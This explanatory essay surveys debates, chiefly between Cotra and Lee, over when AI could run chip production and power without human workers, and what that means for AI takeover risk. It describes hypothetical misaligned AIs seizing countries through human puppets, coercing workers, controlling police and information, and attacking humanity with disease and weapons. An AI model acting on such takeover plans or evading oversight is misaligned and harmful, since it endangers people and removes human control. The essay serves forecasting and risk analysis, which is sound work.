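The plan would become more practical as machines took over more of the work. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, it might find enough who were willing or easy to coerce. Cotra therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether the AI would need a million people or a thousand.

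### Waiting for people to do the work

The AI's easiest option may be to wait until people have automated the economy for their own reasons. The supply chains would not decay, because people would maintain them until robots took over. The AI also would not have to learn chipmaking in secret. Heninger thought people would notice an AI doing this, but chip companies that were using it to run their factories would welcome its progress.

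Cotra thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay widespread automation of the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once the technology works. She reasons that the industry is lightly regulated and is already automating as much of its own research as it can.

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI secretly gains control of one country through a human puppet, builds a robot economy there, and then attacks the rest of the world with diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The essay assumes that nanotechnology is impossible and that no AI is vastly smarter than people. Its rough guess is that building the robot economy might take about a year, with chip factories the main difficulty.

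A year looks too short for one country's robot economy to grow to a size comparable with the world's, as it does in the essay. In Binder's model, the first doubling of a whole economy takes about four years. By the essay's own account, the growth would be difficult to hide, and other countries might attack before it was finished. The delay would also give rival AIs time to take over countries of their own.

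### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation published by Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree about how soon AI could survive without human workers. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

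Lee bases much of his caution on robots he has reported on. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship's sidewalk robots, simple wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. They still aren't, though the company has grown a lot since then. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but they will still need years to replace most taxis. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable robots, and he doesn't think anyone is close to the prototype.

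Part of the problem is that robots have trouble handling objects. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that help with this. Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make the thousands of humanoids that companies already build each year much more useful. Lee lends her view some support by conceding that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, perhaps if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

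Lee's point about repair is harder to answer. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be useless to most companies. An AI might tolerate such failures if robots did the repairs. If each robot broke down weekly and each repair took another robot a day, the robots would spend about a quarter of their time being repaired or repairing others. But they would also use up motors very quickly, and something would have to make the replacements.

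The two also differ over tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. If he is right, chips that lasted seven years would fail long before an AI in the same position could replace them, but chips that lasted for decades might not.

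Cotra gives two reasons to expect AI to do better. Companies would already have trained it on much of this knowledge, because chips are in short supply and automating their production would be profitable. A more intelligent AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that automation would make the factories much more profitable, since machines probably do most of the routine work already. Trial and error would also be slow. A batch of chips takes 14 to 24 weeks, so each production line would complete only two to four full rounds a year, though an AI could run many lines at once and learn from measurements taken during each round.

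Clara Collier, who interviewed them, objected that chip factories depend on thousands of other products, and that nobody may have much reason to train an AI to make the obscure ones. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as chatbots learned history, coding and essay writing together.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra expects AI to first learn to do AI research without people, and within about five years people would only slow that research down. The resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data. Making chips and electricity without people would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. But Lee thinks this last step would take decades.

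### The last one per cent

Lee's deepest disagreement with Cotra may be about how many people an automated economy would still need. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as robots bolted to a factory floor, with a person nearby to bring parts and fix breakdowns. Machines might do 95% to 99% of the work, and companies would keep hiring people for the rest because hiring them would be cheaper than building humanoid robots.

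Cotra asked whether a thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough to sustain a population of AIs that told them what to do. Lee thought it would take tens of millions. He argued that even if a robot did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do the rest, and someone else would have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. When Cotra suggested that millions of robots could do most of the physical work, Lee still didn't believe that thousands of people would be enough.

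Lee does think AI could direct a whole society of such workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people tolerated it. Cotra thinks an AI might skip humanoids by developing microscopic machines that copy themselves, and she doesn't think anyone can put a very low probability on that. Lee suspects any such new approach would take decades.

They agreed more about what evidence would change their minds over the next two or three years. Cotra would like graphs tracking the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoid robots companies make. She would also ask whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Above all, she wants someone to map the whole process of making and powering AI, count the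 people it needs, and track how quickly that number falls.

Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. Rapid growth in their numbers, even if the robots weren't very good, would suggest he was wrong. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still made few humanoids, he would take it as evidence that people would remain essential. Cotra puts less weight on humanoids, because specialised machines could also reduce the number of workers AI needs.

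### How much warning people would get

If an AI had to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, its preparations would probably take years and leave plenty of evidence. Cotra suggests watching for AIs that try to become less dependent on people. An escaped AI buying generators and chip-making equipment would be an obvious reason for alarm.

The evidence would be much harder to interpret if companies were doing the building, because new power stations and robot factories would look like economic growth, and for a while they would be. Cotra also expects a period in which machines do most of the work, people still do some of it, and nobody knows how easily AI could replace them. An AI might work out how easily it could replace the remaining workers before its developers did.

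People could lose control long before AIs could survive without human workers. Cotra thinks AIs might take over the world and hold it securely while people still did essential physical jobs. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes the same point with an example from 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. An AI would therefore need some equally convincing threat, but not robots that could run a chip factory.

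Workers would still have some power over an AI that relied on them, because they could strike or sabotage the machines. But they would depend on many of the same power stations and transport networks as the AI, so shutting these down would hurt them too. They would also have to organise the shutdown while the AI controlled the police and much of what they read.

Warning time is useful only until people lose the ability to resist, which could be long before AI can do without human workers. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2030, AIs gain control of the main governments in 2032, and robots can replace the last essential workers in 2040. People would have only two years to stop the takeover, even though the AIs could not safely kill them until 2040.
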